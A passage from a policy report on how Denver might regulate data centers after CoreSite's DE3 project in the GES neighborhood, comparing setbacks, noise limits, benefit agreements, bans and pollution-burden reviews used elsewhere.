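The Kentucky rule would have prohibited DE3 even if the site had no neighbors. If CoreSite's 13.6 acres were a square, each side would be about 770 feet long, and no point on the property would be at least 500 feet from every edge.

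Rural counties can require a mile of empty land more easily than Denver can. A half-mile minimum distance from homes would rule out about 500 acres around a single house. Tucson's rule might leave Denver with few sites except near the airport. The council could still choose that, but it should map the eligible land first, because a long minimum distance could effectively ban data centers without the council having voted on a ban.

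A shorter minimum distance combined with a noise limit would give developers a reason to build quieter data centers. Franklin County's draft would allow a shorter distance if a sound study supports it. McPherson County requires a solid wall at least four feet higher than the generators but can waive it if a noise plan shows it isn't needed. Walls are less effective against low-pitched noise, so Denver would need to check such plans on the C scale too.

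### Benefit agreements and bans

In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises a government or residents' group benefits such as money, jobs or limits on pollution. Officials who had used these agreements told the federation that they should supplement an ordinance, because they can't fix a gap in the zoning code. All ten agreements the federation reviewed are between developers and local governments, while GES residents want one between themselves and CoreSite.

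St. Louis's agreement requires $30 for each square foot of data center, a total of almost $16 million, for environmental justice, infrastructure and inclusion projects. At that rate, DE3 would owe about $5 million, a hundred times the $50,000 CoreSite has given to local recreation and youth programs. If Denver had required an agreement before approval, residents would have negotiated before the design was final, rather than asking for changes now that the building is nearly finished.

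Under US Supreme Court decisions, the conditions a city puts on a building permit must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportionate to them. A city could more easily defend requiring a developer to pay for air filters at a nearby clinic than for a park across town. Agreements with developers can also restrict the city. The one in DeKalb exempts the developer from ordinances the city passes later, unless the developer chooses to follow them.

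A ban would have stopped DE3 and would be Denver's surest protection against another project like it, but it would also exclude small, clean data centers and do nothing about the dozens already operating in the city. In June, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the country's first local data center ban passed by ballot. Tucson's council has asked staff to look into banning large data centers, after residents said the city's new rules didn't go far enough. Boulder County's approach is close to a ban but allows very small data centers.

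### The problem with industrial land

The usual way to protect homes is to keep data centers in industrial districts, as Boulder and Larimer counties do. In Denver, that would repeat what happened with DE3. Councilman Darrell Watson has pointed out that the city's industrial areas are mostly in communities of color, so keeping data centers away from residential zones may protect other neighborhoods while sending more projects to GES.

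Measuring from homes instead of zoning boundaries would help. Franklin County, Indiana's draft *Data Center Regulations* (2026) would give existing homes beside industrial land the same protection as a residential district. That rule would have covered the apartments near DE3, but perhaps not the senior housing, which wasn't built when CoreSite got its permit. Denver could also protect unbuilt homes that already have a planning application.

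Minneapolis considered putting data centers downtown. The city wants to find uses for empty offices and commercial buildings, according to its *Data centers* page. In the fall, planners proposed allowing data centers as conditional uses in some downtown districts, with limits on the floor area for computing equipment, according to a Govly meeting summary. Special overlay districts would have allowed smaller data centers elsewhere. The wider aims were to limit size, reduce noise and make developers report their planned energy and water use. The council adopted an ordinance on November 12, but the mayor vetoed it and the veto stood. A new version is due for a hearing on December 14.

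The overlay districts drew some of the same objections as DE3. In the bulletin *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis*, a council member opposed data centers anywhere in the city and called it appalling to allow them in cultural corridors and "green zones," a city designation for areas with heavy pollution. The moratorium the city passed exempted downtown data centers under 350,000 square feet. When it passed, another member told Audacy of fears of a strategy to bring more data centers into "already polluted neighborhoods."

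Downtown Denver is a plausible alternative for colocation companies. About half of the city's data center space is already in the central council district, and CoreSite wanted DE3 near its two downtown buildings. But many office floors can't carry heavy racks without reinforcement, and a building of DE3's size would still need somewhere to put its generators in an area where people also live. Data centers can also leave sidewalks empty, which Kansas City's proposal addressed by limiting them to half of a building's ground floor near the street.

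Denver could also consider how much pollution a neighborhood already has. Senate Bill 102, one of the failed state bills, would have required an independent study of combined pollution, public hearings and a benefit agreement for data centers in "disproportionately impacted" communities. It would have applied above 30 MW for one data center or 60 MW for several, so it would not have covered DE3 alone but could have covered the full 66 MW campus. Denver could set a lower threshold and use the state's existing map of these communities.

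Such a test would help GES more than another industrial category would, if the city could reject a project after reviewing the study. If the city could only ask for improvements such as more trees and a wider sidewalk, the neighborhood would still get the generators. The GES Coalition's simpler demand for a ban on new large data centers in heavily polluted neighborhoods would avoid that risk. But a ban could push projects into other industrial areas, so Denver would still need strict noise and generator limits everywhere.

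### Whether these rules work

There is little direct evidence so far on whether these rules work. Cities and counties adopted 33 of the 42 measures the federation reviewed in 2026, and few data centers can have opened under them yet. The review counts and compares rules but does not measure whether neighborhoods became quieter or cleaner. Several people the federation interviewed knew of no data center that had ever closed, so the common requirements for removing abandoned ones remain untested.

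Chandler, Arizona, adopted its ordinance in 2022, making it one of the oldest in the review, and denied a data center's permit in 2025. The denial shows that a local government can refuse a project when it has the authority to decide, which Denver didn't have with DE3, but it isn't evidence that Chandler's rules made the data centers it approved less disruptive to neighbors. Testing that would require comparing noise readings and complaints at similar buildings approved before and after 2022.

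The case for cleaner engines and greater distance is stronger because it doesn't depend on how past zoning rules have worked. A working catalyst removes most nitrogen oxides from hot exhaust, and sound weakens with distance. Hearings and benefit agreements are harder to judge in advance because their effects depend on how officials use them.

Denver could collect some evidence of its own at DE3 by measuring noise and nitrogen dioxide outside the senior housing before the building opens and again as customers move in. The city could then see how much the data center had added. It would need readings on both the A and C scales, day and night, and during generator tests. CoreSite expects to open the building in late 2026, so little time remains for the first measurements.
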